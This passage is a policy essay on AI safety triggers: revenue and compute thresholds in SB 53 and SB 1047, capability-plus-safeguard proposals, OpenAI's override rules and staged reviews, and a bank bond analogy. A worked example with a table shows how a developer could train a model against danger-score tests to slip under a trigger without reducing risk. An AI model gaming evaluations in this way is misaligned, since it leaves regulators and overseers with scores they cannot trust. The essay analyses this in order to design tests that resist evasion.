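California's SB 53 applies its heavier duties only to developers that exceed both a compute threshold and a revenue threshold. Any developer of a model above the compute threshold must report critical safety incidents. Only a "large" developer, which together with its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year, must also publish a safety framework.

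Revenue is easy to check in audited accounts, and including affiliates makes it harder for a company to avoid the rule by splitting itself up. But revenue is a better measure of a company's ability to pay for compliance than of the danger of its models. A new laboratory can raise billions from investors and train a leading model before it sells anything. Compute will usually determine whether the heavier duties apply to an established company, but revenue can be decisive for a new laboratory. Because the law uses the previous year's revenue, a company that first passes $500 million in March won't count as large until the following January.

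California's vetoed bill, SB 1047, paired its compute limit of 10²⁶ operations with a training cost above $100 million. These variables largely overlap, since more operations cost more money. At Heim and Koessler's estimate of $70 million for 10²⁶ operations, $100 million would buy about 1.4 × 10²⁶, so the cost test would have determined which models the bill covered. If computing became half as expensive, a developer could use almost 2.9 × 10²⁶ operations before reaching the same cost. The bill would then have missed models that were more capable, even though neither limit had changed.

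### Capability combined with safeguards

Proposals from late 2026 combine a measure of capability with a measure of safeguards. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) sets out five principles for legislation. According to a Greek news report, InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026), the fifth would let the government block a model's training or deployment if its capabilities passed certain limits without a matching improvement in safeguards.

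It makes sense to require both high capability and weak protection, because a capable model with strong protection may pose little risk. But an error in either measurement can let a dangerous model through. Suppose 100 models are both highly capable and poorly protected. If capability tests detect 80 percent of them and an independent audit finds the weak protection in 80 percent of those, the rule blocks only 64.

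Placing the burden of proof on developers can improve that result. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published the same day as Amodei's proposals, would require developers to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before crossing each successive capability threshold. If auditors treated unclear evidence as a failure and only 10 percent of poorly protected models passed, the rule would block 72 of the 100. It would also delay a larger number of well-protected models whose developers couldn't yet prove that their safeguards were sufficient.

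OpenAI suggests basing the capability thresholds on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, "alongside other evaluations". It doesn't specify how to combine them. If crossing either threshold were enough to set off the trigger, capability tests could catch gains from later training that perplexity misses. If both were required, a model with a large gain of that kind might not set it off. OpenAI acknowledges that interpreting shared standards will require some judgment.

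### Company frameworks

OpenAI's published rules let the company override a finding in either direction. It can make a finding stricter by treating a model as having crossed a threshold when it can't rule that out, as it did with GPT-5 in biology.

OpenAI can still relax the duty that follows from that finding if a rival releases an equally dangerous model without comparable safeguards. An outsider who looked only at how cautiously OpenAI classifies its models would miss this second override. A rule that let the company tighten classifications but not relax the resulting duties would keep those duties in place whatever rivals released.

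Since the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI has used several checks in sequence. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes three stages: research, use by employees and release to the public. A model needs a safety review before it can advance. If each of the two reviews stopped half of the unsafe models that reached it, a quarter of all unsafe models would reach the public. But every unsafe model would still go through the research stage, where the breach began, so the company also needs checks during training.

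These reviews also depend on judgment. OpenAI considers whether the combined protections are sufficient for the model's capabilities and access. Its determinations "may be reviewed" with its advisory group, but that wording leaves it unclear when such a review is mandatory. Even with more evidence and more stages, the same people's preferences can still affect every decision.

### How several routes affect gaming

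Giving a trigger several ways to fire can make it harder to evade, but adding just one more can make the outcome worse. For example, the developer described earlier has ten weeks to lower a danger score from 70 to 55. A week spent reducing risk lowers the score by 1 point and expected harm by $4 million, while a week spent training against the test lowers the score by 3 points and leaves expected harm unchanged.

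Now suppose there are several tests, and that reducing risk lowers every score by 1 point a week, but training against one test doesn't change the scores on the others.

| When the trigger fires | Weeks on risk | Weeks on scores | Does it fire? | Expected harm before safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A single test is above 55 | 7.5 | 2.5 | No | $70 million |
| Both of two tests are above 55 | 7.5 | 2.5 | No | $70 million |
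| Either of two tests is above 55 | 0 | 10 | No | $100 million |
| Any of three tests is above 55 | 10 | 0 | Yes | $60 million |

If both tests must fire to set off the trigger, the developer needs to lower only one score, so the second test does nothing to prevent gaming. If either test is enough, the developer can just manage to avoid the trigger, but only by spending all ten weeks lowering the scores, which leaves no time to reduce risk. With three tests, any one of which is enough, the developer can't lower all the scores in time, so it spends the ten weeks reducing risk and then adds the safeguards.

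A regulator therefore needs enough separate tests to make evasion fail, because merely making evasion more expensive can backfire. The tests must also differ in content. If all three used the same kinds of question, training against one would lower the scores on all of them, and the result would again be $70 million.

### Evidence from bank bonds

Banks have used a measured trigger alongside official judgment for years. Contingent convertible bonds turn into shares, or lose some or all of their value, when the issuing bank gets into serious trouble. The measured trigger is usually the bank's capital ratio, which compares its highest-quality capital with its risk-adjusted assets. Many of these bonds also absorb losses if officials decide that the bank would otherwise fail.

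Credit Suisse reported a capital ratio of 14.1 percent at the end of 2022, about twice the 7 percent trigger on many of its bonds. On 19 March 2023, as UBS agreed to take over the bank, the Swiss regulator FINMA ordered Credit Suisse to write down about 16 billion francs of the bonds to zero. FINMA relied on an emergency ordinance and on a clause in the bond contracts that covered extraordinary government support.

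The ratio did not reflect the crisis because it measures a bank's ability to absorb losses, while Credit Suisse was losing the confidence of its customers, who had withdrawn more than 100 billion francs in the last quarter of 2022. Officials could take that into account, much as the Commission can designate an AI model that falls below the compute limit.

But bondholders sued over the override, and in October 2025 the Swiss Federal Administrative Court held that the write-down had no sufficient legal basis, partly because the bank had still been adequately capitalised. FINMA said it would appeal. The case suggests that a law should state the grounds for an override clearly, especially if officials may use it when the measured variable shows no problem.

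The comparison with AI has limits. Banks calculate capital ratios under common rules and publish them regularly, while AI companies still run different tests. FINMA acted when Credit Suisse already needed a rescue, so the case doesn't show that officials would intervene early enough to avert a disaster. The write-down mainly determined who paid for the bank's losses, whereas an AI trigger is meant to prevent harm.

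The most important difference is who has the power to override. FINMA is a public authority and didn't stand to profit from sparing the bondholders. A chief executive who decides whether the company's own model needs more safeguards is also responsible for its sales.
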